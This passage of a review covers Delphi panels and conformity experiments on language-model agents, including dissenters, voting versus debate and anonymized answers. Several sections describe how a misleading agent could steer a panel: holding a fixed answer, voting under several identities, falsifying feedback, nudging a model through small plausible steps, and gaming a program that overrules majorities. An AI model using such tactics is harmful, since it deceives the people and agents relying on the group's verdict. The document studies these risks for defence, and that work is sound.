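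That expectation helps only when the first answer is right, as it nearly always was with these lines. An engineer who has misread the code and written "no flaw" may be slower to accept a correction. Counting the written answers as the vote is one way to avoid this problem, since nobody then has to resist group pressure, but shared errors would remain.

### The Delphi method and the nominal group technique

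Many groups want their members to learn from one another, and two well-known procedures try to allow this with less social pressure. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, passes all communication through a moderator. Following the advice of Rowe and Wright (2001), it goes like this:

1. The moderator recruits five to 20 experts whose knowledge differs, and keeps their answers anonymous.
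2. Each expert privately sends in an estimate and the reasons for it.
3. The moderator sends everyone the average estimate and all the reasons.
4. Each expert keeps or revises their estimate. Two or three rounds of estimates are usually enough.
5. The average of the last round becomes the group's answer.

In the nominal group technique, members meet in one room but can talk only at set times. They first write down their ideas in silence. Then each person in turn reads out one idea while a facilitator lists it on a board, and nobody comments until the list is complete. The group then discusses the ideas to clarify them. Finally, each member ranks the ideas privately and the facilitator adds up the rankings. Members write their first ideas and rank the final list in private, but they still have to propose unpopular ideas aloud in front of the group.

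Collins reports in *Improving deliberation* that Rowe and Wright's review found Delphi groups superior to "statistical groups" in 12 of 14 studies. In a statistical group, people answer separately and their answers are averaged. This suggests that a controlled exchange is usually better than none, but it doesn't show how Delphi compares with an ordinary meeting.

Earlier experiments had disagreed about that comparison, so Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, tested it on 4,000 people in groups of 20. Each group estimated one number. Half of the groups discussed the question in a chat room for three minutes. In the other half, people saw only one another's numbers and revised their own several times over the same period. The group's average moved closer to the truth in 54 percent of the discussions and 45 percent of the numerical exchanges,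 and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50 percent. The numerical exchange was a simplified version of Delphi, without experts or reasons, so the full method may do better.

### Estimates that converge without improving

Anonymous feedback can make a group look more reliable than it is. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered each question five times, estimating quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Between attempts, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and nothing for the rest. They earned money only for accurate estimates, so they had no financial reason to conform.

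When the students saw others' estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to lie nearer the edge of the range of estimates, where someone relying on the group would be less likely to look for it.

Individuals can become more accurate even when the group's average does not. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so its squared error is 100, which is the individuals' average squared error of 1,000 minus a variance of 900. If they move to 80 and 100, the average is still 90, but the individuals' average squared error falls to 200 and the variance to 100. Both people are now closer to the true number,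 but it is at the edge of their range instead of inside it. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that individual error had fallen.

### When sharing estimates helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that a group's estimates can become more accurate when its members see one another's answers. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition. In the decentralized networks, each person saw the estimates of the same number of others, while in the centralized ones everyone saw the estimates of the same central person. People in the control condition revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks, but in the centralized ones they were as likely to get worse as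 to get better.

Sample size may explain part of the conflict with Lorenz and colleagues. Becker calculates that the Zurich experiment had too few groups to detect the improvement he would have expected. The rest depends on who influences whom. In a standard model of opinion change, each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their own and their neighbors':

new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of neighbors' estimates

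Suppose the truth is 100 and three people, who can all see one another's guesses, guess 100, 60 and 50. Their average is 70. If everyone has an α of 0.5, they move to 77.5, 67.5 and 65, and the average is still 70. If the accurate person has an α of 0.8 instead, she moves only to 91, and the average rises to 74.5. Everyone has the same number of listeners, but she has more influence because she is less willing to change her guess.

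In the 2017 experiment, more accurate people revised their answers less. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports the same pattern among clinicians. But this pattern isn't guaranteed. In the experiment with 4,000 people, groups that exchanged numbers improved when their accurate members were stubborn and got worse when their inaccurate members were, with no clear gain overall.

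The shape of the first estimates matters as well. In the Zurich data, the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The true number was 198 and the median guess was 170. Almost any student who gained extra influence would have pulled that average down towards the truth. When the estimates are evenly spread around the truth, giving one person extra influence mostly adds that person's error. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found this pattern. Concentrated influence helped when the first estimates included extreme outliers and hurt when they didn't. (Lorenz and colleagues measured a group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which outliers distort much less, so their groups had less of this kind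 of error to correct.)

Open discussion concentrates influence because some people talk more than others. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát found that discussion made the group's average estimate more accurate in 69 percent of groups when most members started on the same side of the average as the truth, and in 40 percent when most started on the other side. Whether the most talkative member started on the same side as the truth also predicted whether the average improved, yet talkative people were hardly more accurate than anyone else. When members exchange only numerical estimates, they can't gain influence by talking more, which is a good reason to use this method when a member may be trying to mislead the group.

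A misleading agent can still steer a Delphi panel by never changing its answer. Suppose four honest people start at the true value of 100, each with an α of 0.5, and a misleading agent always answers zero. The honest estimates fall to 87.5 after one revision, 76.6 after two and 26 after ten. They eventually approach zero, as honest agents' beliefs did in the martingale model. Limiting Delphi to two or three rounds therefore protects the panel from much of this drift, as well as saving time.

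### False feedback

Delphi panelists know only what the moderator tells them about the rest of the panel. *Delphi Critique*, an early attack on the method, accused it of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

*Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, from Iowa State University, tests whether a moderator could manipulate a panel. People with more than enough mathematical training for the task estimated the areas of irregular shapes in an online Delphi exercise, and received a false group answer between rounds. Most moved towards it, and repeating the procedure strengthened the effect. Their confidence mostly rose over the rounds, as it did in Zurich, where the feedback was genuine, so a panel's growing confidence is no evidence that it is getting closer to the truth.

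The task had correct answers that the panelists could work out. Organizations often use Delphi for forecasts and judgments of risk, where panelists have less to check the feedback against, so a dishonest moderator could plausibly do more damage. But these panelists were estimating shapes in an exercise, and people with a reputation or a budget at stake might resist more.

Deutsch and Gerard's booth experiment is a second test of false feedback, because an accomplice worked the lights. The numbers in the table therefore also measure how far someone who controls the display can push people, and how much writing down an answer first helps them resist.

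A participant can also distort the feedback. Lorenz and colleagues had to remove several estimates because people had entered enormous numbers for fun, in some cases to see how far the group's average would move. If 11 people answer 170 and the twelfth answers 12,170, the average rises to 1,170 but the median stays at 170, so reporting the median greatly reduces the effect of a single absurd answer. Showing every estimate would also let members spot it. This may not reduce accuracy, since Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found comparable improvements whether people saw all the estimates or only their average.

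### Posing as many, and sources nobody can see

A few extra ordinary answers are harder to notice than one extreme number. Suppose the software panel votes anonymously online and its misleading agent, which always votes "safe", registers three times. All four honest members must now be right to outvote it. If each is right 70 percent of the time, they outvote it 24 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when it had one vote. Members who read the answers before voting could also mistake the agent's three answers for independent confirmation.

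An organizer can prevent this by checking each member's identity and hiding it only from the other members. The panel then has to trust the organizer, who is best placed to falsify the feedback. If the organizer publishes every first-round answer, each member can confirm that their own appears unchanged, but they can't tell whether any of the others are invented.

Even when every answer comes from a different real person, anonymity removes information that members could use to judge it. Deutsch and Gerard noted that people usually trust members of their own group more because they have seen that those members' judgments are reliable and believe that their intentions are good. Readers of an unsigned note can't assess its writer's reliability or intentions. If the engineer who wrote the update anonymously calls it safe, colleagues who would have discounted her opinion will count it like any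 other. They will also give no extra weight to an anonymous warning from the person who found the last three flaws.

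## Experiments on language models with one correct dissenter

In Asch's experiments, a single partner who gave the right answer cut subjects' errors by about three quarters. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a correct peer protects a language model in the same way, and their results seem to contradict each other. The peer prevented most of the conformity in one study but made no difference on average in the other.

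### Three peers who argue

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They chose 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy for which the model, working alone, gave the correct answer a probability above 80 percent. For each question, they picked one wrong answer and had three other small models each write two or three persuasive sentences for it. Llama then read the question and the three arguments, followed by a statement that all three models agreed.

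Chat models receive text in turns labeled as coming from the user, the model itself or a tool such as a search engine. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the peers' arguments in the user's turn, in turns labeled as Llama's own earlier output, or in tool results. They measured yield, the share of questions on which Llama gave up its correct answer for the peers' wrong one. When all three peers argued for the wrong answer, yield was 75.75 percent in the user's turn and 97.75 percent in each of the other two positions. When one peer argued for the correct answer instead, yield fell to 5.25 percent in the user's turn, 24.5 percent in Llama's own output and 44.25 percent in tool results.

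Replacing a peer adds a correct voice and removes a wrong one. The runs with four peers help separate these effects because they add a correct peer to the original three wrong ones, although a fourth model also shared the job of writing the arguments. In the user's turn, yield in these runs was 12.75 percent, so adding the correct voice accounts for nearly all of the drop seen when a peer was replaced. In tool results, adding it lowered yield only to 76.75 percent, so most of the drop from replacing a peer came from removing a wrong voice.

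A lone dissenter helped less as the number of opponents grew:

| Wrong peers facing one correct peer | Yield, user's turn | Yield, model's own output | Yield, tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.25% | 24.5% | 44.25% |
| 3 | 12.75% | 60.25% | 76.75% |
| 4 | 16.5% | 71% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 74.25% | not given |

Some of the dissenter's benefit may come from removing the statement that everyone agreed, which would be false of a divided group. But that can't explain the whole benefit. When the three wrong arguments appeared as the model's own output without that statement, yield was still 70.25 percent, compared with 24.5 percent with a dissenter.

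A peer that disagreed and named the correct answer without giving a reason had 80 to 90 percent of the effect of one that made a full argument. It held yield to 13.25 percent in the user's turn, 34.75 percent in the model's own output and 55.25 percent in tool results. In the last two places, it worked better than a dissenter who gave a deliberately weak argument. Kumarappan and Mujoo also outnumbered the dissenter three to one in the user's turn, with the extra wrong peer imitating the style of the correct argument. Yield rose to 20.75 percent, still 55 points below the level with three unanimous peers.

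Kumarappan and Mujoo based these figures on Llama's internal activity rather than its written answers. They ended each prompt with the opening words of an answer, so that the model's next step would be to name a letter, and recorded the activity at that point. A question counted towards yield if the activity was closer to the usual pattern for the wrong letter than to the pattern for the right one. With this forced opening, a dissenter among four peers lowered yield from 80.25 to 12.75 percent. Without it, yield fell from 68 to 36.25 percent, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on how yield is measured.

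A check on 50 questions makes it unlikely that the benefit is only an artifact of this method. Llama gave the correct letter an average probability of 18 percent with three wrong peers and 84 percent when one of them dissented. Kumarappan and Mujoo then copied the model's internal state, partway through its processing, from the run with the dissenter into the run without one. This raised the probability of the correct letter to 60 percent, so the dissenter had changed something in that state that the answer depended on.

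Researchers often blame this kind of yielding on training with human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families with their base versions, which had learned only to predict text. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base version yielded at least as often as the finished model. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of yielding to arguments in its own output fell from 92 percent to 37.9 percent after the later training. The tendency therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, and later training sometimes reduces it. The comparison used only unanimous peers, so it doesn't show whether a dissenter helps a base model.

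### Six bare answers against one

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 models with dissent that was harder to use because it came without an explanation. Seven peers each stated only a letter, and in the ally condition the fourth peer gave the correct one. Average conformity was 13.3 percent without an ally and 14.1 percent with one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 3.0, which rules out an average benefit close to the one Asch found.

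The effect of an ally differed between small and large models, which the average does not show. Five of the 12 models conformed more with an ally than without one, and all five had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). The largest increase was 9.6 points, in Qwen 2.5 7B, where "7B" means 7 billion parameters. All four models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed less with an ally, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

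Adding more allies helped everyone eventually:

| Correct peers out of seven | Conformity, 3B to 4B | Conformity, 7B to 14B | Conformity, 27B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The smaller models seem to have roughly followed whichever answer had more support, so a lone ally helped them little. For people in Asch's experiments, by contrast, the first ally mattered most.

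Soffer and colleagues also told each model which group it belonged to and labeled every peer as a member of that group or of another. The groups were AI and human, the model's own family and GPT, or simply blue and green. These are the average conformity rates, with and without an instruction to reason before answering:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
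|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group, answer only | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group, answer only | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Model's own group, with reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Other group, with reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

When models answered without reasoning, a correct answer from an outsider made them more likely to follow their own group's wrong one, perhaps because the outsider drew attention to the boundary between the groups. The effect was stronger when the labels concerned trustworthiness. When the model and the majority had a safety credential and the correct ally lacked it, conformity rose from 23.5 to 35.8 percent. Anyone who controls the labels could therefore make an honest dissenter increase conformity without changing what it wrote.

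Reasoning removed most of this harm, but it didn't make a single unlabeled ally much more useful. With reasoning, conformity was 6.7 percent without an ally and 6.0 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models can't be the main explanation, because both experiments included Llama 3.1 8B. It yielded on at least three quarters of the questions when Kumarappan and Mujoo's unanimous peers argued with it, but its average conformity was no higher than 16.9 percent in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Much of the difference probably comes from the arguments, since the yield rate in the user's turn fell from 75.75 to 30.25 percent when Kumarappan and Mujoo had the peers give weak reasons.

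Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter therefore had far more pressure to relieve. A rate of 13.3 percent can't fall by 70 points, but it could have fallen by three quarters, as the rate did for Asch's subjects. The low starting point therefore doesn't explain why the ally had no average effect.

The size of the majority probably isn't enough to explain the contradiction either. Soffer and colleagues' ally faced six opponents instead of two, but they put the peers' answers in the user's turn, where Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter still cut yield from 78 to 20 percent against five opponents. The size of the majority mattered a lot when the answers appeared as the model's own output. In that setup, Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter lowered yield by 73 points against two opponents but by only 26 points against four.

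The two teams also selected their questions differently. Kumarappan and Mujoo required the model to be confident, while Soffer and colleagues kept any question it had answered correctly once. Some of those correct answers would have been guesses. If a model knows the answers to 65 out of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will guess about 9 correctly, so about 12 percent of its correct answers are luck. When a model has only guessed, it has no knowledge for an ally to support, and the ally's one answer against six is weak evidence.

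In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) show how much lucky guesses can matter. They tested 23 open models on a broad set of exam questions and found that four peers who agreed on a wrong answer overturned 22.8 percent of right answers. They then separated out the right answers that a model had kept when only one wrong peer contradicted it, since these were more likely to reflect knowledge. Four peers overturned 14.7 percent of those and 73.4 percent of the rest. This split somewhat exaggerates the role of guessing, because it also sorts questions by how easily a model yields to peers.

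In their experiment with a dissenter, the peers gave only their answers, as in Soffer and colleagues' study, but there were fewer peers and the models had at least 14 billion parameters. One correct dissenter lowered conformity from 22.8 to 15.3 percent on the exam questions, from 54.8 to 46.0 percent on difficult science questions, and from 71.0 to 54.9 percent on questions about obscure facts. A dissenter's answer can evidently help a model resist the majority even without reasons, though it helped less than Asch's partner helped people.

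The most plausible account is that a dissenter helps most when a model knows the answer but a persuasive, united group has pushed it away from that answer. A model that is unsure may simply follow the balance of the answers it sees, and a lone dissenter is usually outnumbered. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found a pattern like this in GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 5.6 percent when none of four peers had the right answer, 14.0 percent when one did, 61.2 percent when two did and 89.2 percent when three did. Nobody has yet tested this account by varying arguments, group size and confidence within a single experiment.

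### Conformity with no speaker

The effects that all of these papers attribute to peer influence might not depend on peers. A prompt that reports a peer's wrong answer also shows the model that answer, and seeing it might have the same effect if the prompt didn't attribute it to anyone.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two. Six small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions and then answered them again after Hu and Qu inserted some text. In the main condition, the text stated a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone. These are the shares of right answers that the models gave up:

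| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to check the answer | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Adding ordinary people as supporters of the wrong answer therefore didn't increase its effect. The models gave up only 15.2 percent of their right answers when the inserted answer was an option that didn't exist, so they weren't merely reacting to extra text. A single unattributed line swayed two of the models more than six differently named speakers did. Kumarappan and Mujoo similarly found that Llama yielded on 64 percent of questions after reading one sentence that asserted the wrong answer, with no peers in the prompt.

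This result means that a conformity rate of 60 or 70 percent may have very little to do with other agents. To measure their influence, an experimenter has to subtract the rate that the same words produce when they aren't attributed to anyone. The result doesn't show that the models were behaving senselessly, since a repeated statement can be evidence even without a named source.

Even peers who abstain can affect a model's judgment. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six models judged whether texts were harmful. Working alone, they wrongly flagged 36.4 percent of harmless texts on average. After reading that six peers had abstained, they judged the texts again and flagged 56.5 percent. Some of that increase may come from being asked twice. If an experiment compared the models' answers after seeing wrong peers only with their first answers,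 it would wrongly count the whole increase as an effect of the peers' opinions.

Neither Kumarappan and Mujoo nor Soffer and colleagues tested what happens when the correct answer appears among the wrong ones without being attributed to a speaker. Llama's improvement may therefore have come from the presence of an ally, or only from the correct answer appearing in the prompt. The strong effect of the bare assertion fits the second explanation, and Hussain and Nielbo also attribute their dissenter's effect to what it said rather than to the break in unanimity. But Soffer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues in which a peer with a different wrong answer also reduced conformity, as Asch's wrong dissenters did among people.

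If a dissenter helps through the content of its answer, someone defending a panel can have a program deliver that answer and keep most of the benefit, even if the program hides who wrote it. But a wrong dissenter would then be much less useful than one was to Asch's subjects.

### Changing an answer for good reasons

A model can also change its answer because it has reconsidered the question. Hao and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions, then focused on 1,040 on which the copies had disagreed. When they asked each copy to reconsider without showing it anything from the others, 37 percent of the answers changed. More of these changes corrected an error than introduced one.

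Hao and colleagues counted a change as conformity only if the copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had chosen. Under this stricter test, 960 of the stable answers (29.3 percent) changed. Of these, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another, so preventing all 960 changes would have made the individual answers slightly less accurate.

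The experiments with a dissenter can't measure the trade-off between resisting peers who are wrong and learning from peers who are right, because they use questions that the model first answered correctly and then show it answers from peers who are mostly wrong. Every change towards the majority is then an error, so a model that ignored its peers would get a perfect score. In a real group, several peers who agree are often right, and a model that ignores them is of little use.

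Hussain and Nielbo measured how often a model that was wrong accepted its peers' unanimous correct answer. They tried five ways of prompting a model to resist its peers while still answering immediately. The methods that significantly protected right answers also made the models less likely to correct wrong ones. The strongest of the earlier methods, which prompts the model to reflect on its answer, saved 7.9 percent of right answers on the broad exam questions but lost 15.3 percent of the possible corrections.

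Asking the models to work through the problem first worked better. On exam subjects where they could usually derive the answer, they kept 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On the difficult science questions and the obscure facts, reasoning had the same drawback as the other methods. The lower conformity that Soffer and colleagues found with reasoning could reflect better judgment on some tasks and greater resistance to correction on others.

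### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Soffer and colleagues' 12 models date from 2024 and early 2025, as do the main models in the experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo and by Hao and colleagues. Hussain and Nielbo's pool included some models from 2026, none with more than 70 billion parameters. Because small models are cheap, companies still use them in large groups of agents, so the results are still relevant, but they may not apply to the strongest systems.

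A model's size and age are poor guides to how much it conforms. In that pool, conformity on the broad exam questions ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 percent and was unrelated to the number of parameters a model used for each answer, though models that were more accurate on their own conformed less. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8 percent of agents built on Qwen 3.5 4B gave in to their peers, compared with 39 percent of those built on the larger Qwen 3.6 27B.

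Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. In a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna usually filled in the adjective "relentless". Each model then chose a word from a list, first alone and later after reading that other participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

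All six models conformed, but only towards plausible words. When ten participants agreed on a word that the model itself sometimes wrote, the share of its choices that matched theirs rose by 49 percentage points. The share rose by 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favorite, and did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. For words that the models sometimes wrote, the increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant produced an average increase of 22 points.

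Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so a model that switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The participants were also always unanimous, so we can't tell whether an ally would protect a current model. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone who wanted to steer such a model would do better to lead it through small, plausible steps than to assert something far-fetched. On the software panel, that might mean first getting a flaw described as minor, then as unlikely to matter, and finally as no reason to delay the update. An ally who spoke up only at the last step might be too late.

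## Experiments on separate votes and anonymous answers among AI agents

A misleading agent can't lead the others through small, plausible steps if they vote before they read anything it has written. Separate votes also take less computation than a debate, because each agent answers only once. However, agents who never talk to each other may be less accurate.

### Votes compared with debates

Choi and colleagues, whose martingale model predicts that debate leaves the average agent no more accurate, also measured how much accuracy a group gives up by not debating. They used groups of five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B and seven tasks: arithmetic, school math problems, medical exam questions, formal logic, common-sense questions, choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven:

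| Procedure | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Five rounds through a central agent | 66.7% | 56.7% |

In the last two rows, one agent combined the others' answers into a new response each round.

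The Qwen result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote on first answers was right 99 percent of the time and the vote after two rounds of debate only 76 percent. Without arithmetic, both procedures average about 73 percent. Wrong sums tend to differ, so the right answer usually wins a vote easily, while in a debate each mistake can spread. With Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points better than debate without arithmetic. Debate did better on a few tasks, such as common-sense questions with Qwen (85.7 percent against 83.0), but a difference that small could be chance.

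Choi and colleagues also tested the larger Qwen 2.5 32B on two tasks, and the scores for voting and ordinary debate differed by less than a point on both. Du and colleagues had earlier found that debate was clearly better on arithmetic, with three agents and an older model, so the comparison depends partly on the setup. But the newer results give little reason to think that a group of identical agents loses much by voting without debating first.

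Every agent in these experiments had all the information the question contained. In a hidden profile, a vote on first answers would still favor the wrong option. Voting also requires answers that a program can count. When Choi and colleagues had agents summarize news articles, they had no obvious way to take a majority vote, so they compared the best summary from each round instead.

### Agreement after discussion

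Discussion can make a group look far more certain than its members' separate answers would. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reconstructed 100 real groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to pick to test a rule. One AI agent stood in for each person and started from that person's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 percent reached full agreement. The matching AI groups did so 85 percent of the time when the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran in ordinary chat mode and 96 percent of the time in reasoning mode.

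In chat mode, 31 percent of all 100 groups ended in agreement when Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, compared with 87 percent when the messages were visible. In reasoning mode, 91 percent agreed even with the messages hidden. Separate votes can't make agents independent if they all reason their way to the same answer.

When Shao replaced the familiar cards with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same, the reasoning groups still agreed 99 percent of the time. Of all groups, 74 percent agreed on a wrong answer.

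### What agents retain after they yield

An agent that gives in to the majority may still be working out the basis of its original answer. *Silent Dissent* describes a way to detect this. The researchers asked agents, for example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, first alone and then after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer, Madrid, depends on an intermediate fact, Spain, that nobody mentions. As each agent began its second answer, the researchers translated its internal state into a ranked list of words it was disposed to produce and checked whether the intermediate fact was in the top 100.

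Among agents that had given in to the majority, the fact appeared there more often than an unrelated name did. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 4B, 24 in Gemma 4 E4B and 22 in Qwen 3.6 27B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers hid the agent's own first answer, the difference was at least 25 points in all four models. The models could therefore work out the premise of the right answer from the question while stating the majority's answer.

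There is good reason to record agents' answers before discussion, because a final vote doesn't distinguish an agent that gave up the right answer from one that never had it. A record of first answers shows the difference without anyone having to inspect the model's internal state.

Showing agents their own first answers can also help them resist. Qwen 3.5 4B gave in on 8 percent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 percent when it couldn't. Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma also gave in more often when they couldn't see their earlier answers, much as Deutsch and Gerard's subjects made more errors when they hadn't written anything down. Llama, however, gave in more often with its answer visible (90 percent of questions) than with it hidden (71 percent). All the first answers in this comparison were right, so it doesn't show how often seeing a first answer would make an agent keep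 a wrong one.

*Silent Dissent* doesn't establish that the agents still believed their original answers. Agents that had given in also represented the premise behind the peers' wrong answer, so representing a premise can't be the same as accepting it. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the original premise, the original answer returned in up to 41 percent of cases in Qwen 3.5 4B and 19 percent in Qwen 3.6 27B, compared with 8 or 9 percent for an unrelated premise. The same intervention had almost no effect in Gemma and none in Llama.

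A missing premise is just as hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the original premise nearly disappeared from the internal readings of three of the four models. The agents may have had no need to work it out. Votes based on the internal readings were also no more accurate than votes based on the agents' stated answers. After one round of free debate among three copies of a model, the plurality of stated answers was correct 71 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 79 percent for votes based on the readings.

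### Overruling the majority

A record of how agents changed their answers could also help a group decide when to overrule the majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions separately and then debate for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them, about one in four. Always siding with the lone agent would have lowered accuracy sharply, but a perfect rule for when to do so would have raised it from 74.3 to 84.3 percent.

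To approximate such a rule, He and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on 22 features of each debate. These included how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, how many agents in the majority had switched from the minority's answer, and whether the minority held its position and kept offering new arguments. The trees overruled 39 majorities correctly and 9 incorrectly, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. GPT-4o, judging the same debates directly, overruled 70 correctly and 94 incorrectly, which lowered accuracy.

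The 1.7-point gain is probably slightly overstated. For each set of questions, He and colleagues used the results on that same set to choose how readily the program should overrule a majority. With the best single setting for all the sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

In six of the nine incorrect decisions, the majority had been right for good reasons, but the lone agent had behaved like a correct minority by holding its position, offering arguments that seemed independent, or sounding confident. A misleading agent could do all of this deliberately. It would lose a plain vote to two honest agents with the right answer, but a program that rewards persistence and new arguments gives it another way to win. He and colleagues didn't test their program against such an agent.

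### Removing the labels "self" and "peer"

In an ordinary debate, an agent's prompt labels the agent's previous answer "your most recent opinion" and the rest as other agents' opinions. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested response anonymization, which presents all the answers as opinions from agents and shuffles them, so nothing marks which one the agent wrote.

To measure the effect, they looked at cases in which an agent and its one visible peer disagreed. They defined conformity as the probability that the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the probability that it keeps its own. In the martingale model, every answer an agent reads adds the same amount to that answer's weight. Choi and colleagues now let the amount depend on the label, which gives

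conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T

Here b_peer and b_self are the weights the agent already gives to the two answers, w_peer and w_self are the amounts it adds because of the labels, and T is the total weight after the update. The first bracket is the belief term and the second is the identity term.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on the peer's. If, with labels, it adds 1 for its own answer and 3 for the peer's, both weights become 7, and it is as likely to switch as to stay because the identity term of +2 cancels the belief term of −2. Without labels, it might add 2 for each, giving weights of 8 and 6. The difference between conformity and obstinacy would then be −2/14, or about −0.14, and the agent would lean towards the answer it already thought more likely.

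For identical agents, the belief term should average zero over many disagreements, because neither agent should systematically favor its own answer more strongly than the other does. An average difference far from zero therefore suggests that the labels are affecting the agents.

The largest difference occurred with Qwen 2.5 32B on medical questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. With labels, agents that disagreed with their peer adopted its answer 80.0 percent of the time and kept their own 19.2 percent of the time, a difference of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, they adopted the peer's answer 51.2 percent of the time and kept their own 48.8 percent, and the difference fell to 2.4 points. Across five models and four tasks, the labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations. Anonymization usually brought the difference close to zero,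 but in three combinations it was still more than 10 points in either direction.

On the same medical questions, Qwen 2.5 32B also became better at distinguishing good corrections from bad ones. Agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64 percent less often, but corrected a wrong answer only 15 percent less often.

Yet the groups' accuracy stayed about the same across the tasks. Choi and colleagues point out that removing labels gives the agents no new evidence, so their martingale model predicts no improvement on average. The final vote may also hide some of the benefit, since keeping one agent from abandoning a right answer affects the result only if it changes which answer gets the most votes.

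Hiding names could do harm if it also hid who the experts were. Choi and colleagues tested this by telling one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to act as a doctor. Anonymization reduced conformity to both the "doctor" and an ordinary assistant by a third. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant, so anonymization hid no real expertise.

### Agreement without names

Most of these tests gave each agent only one peer. With several peers, an agent that can't tell which answer is its own can still see how many agents gave each answer. If four peers gave one answer and the agent gave another, it sees four answers against one.

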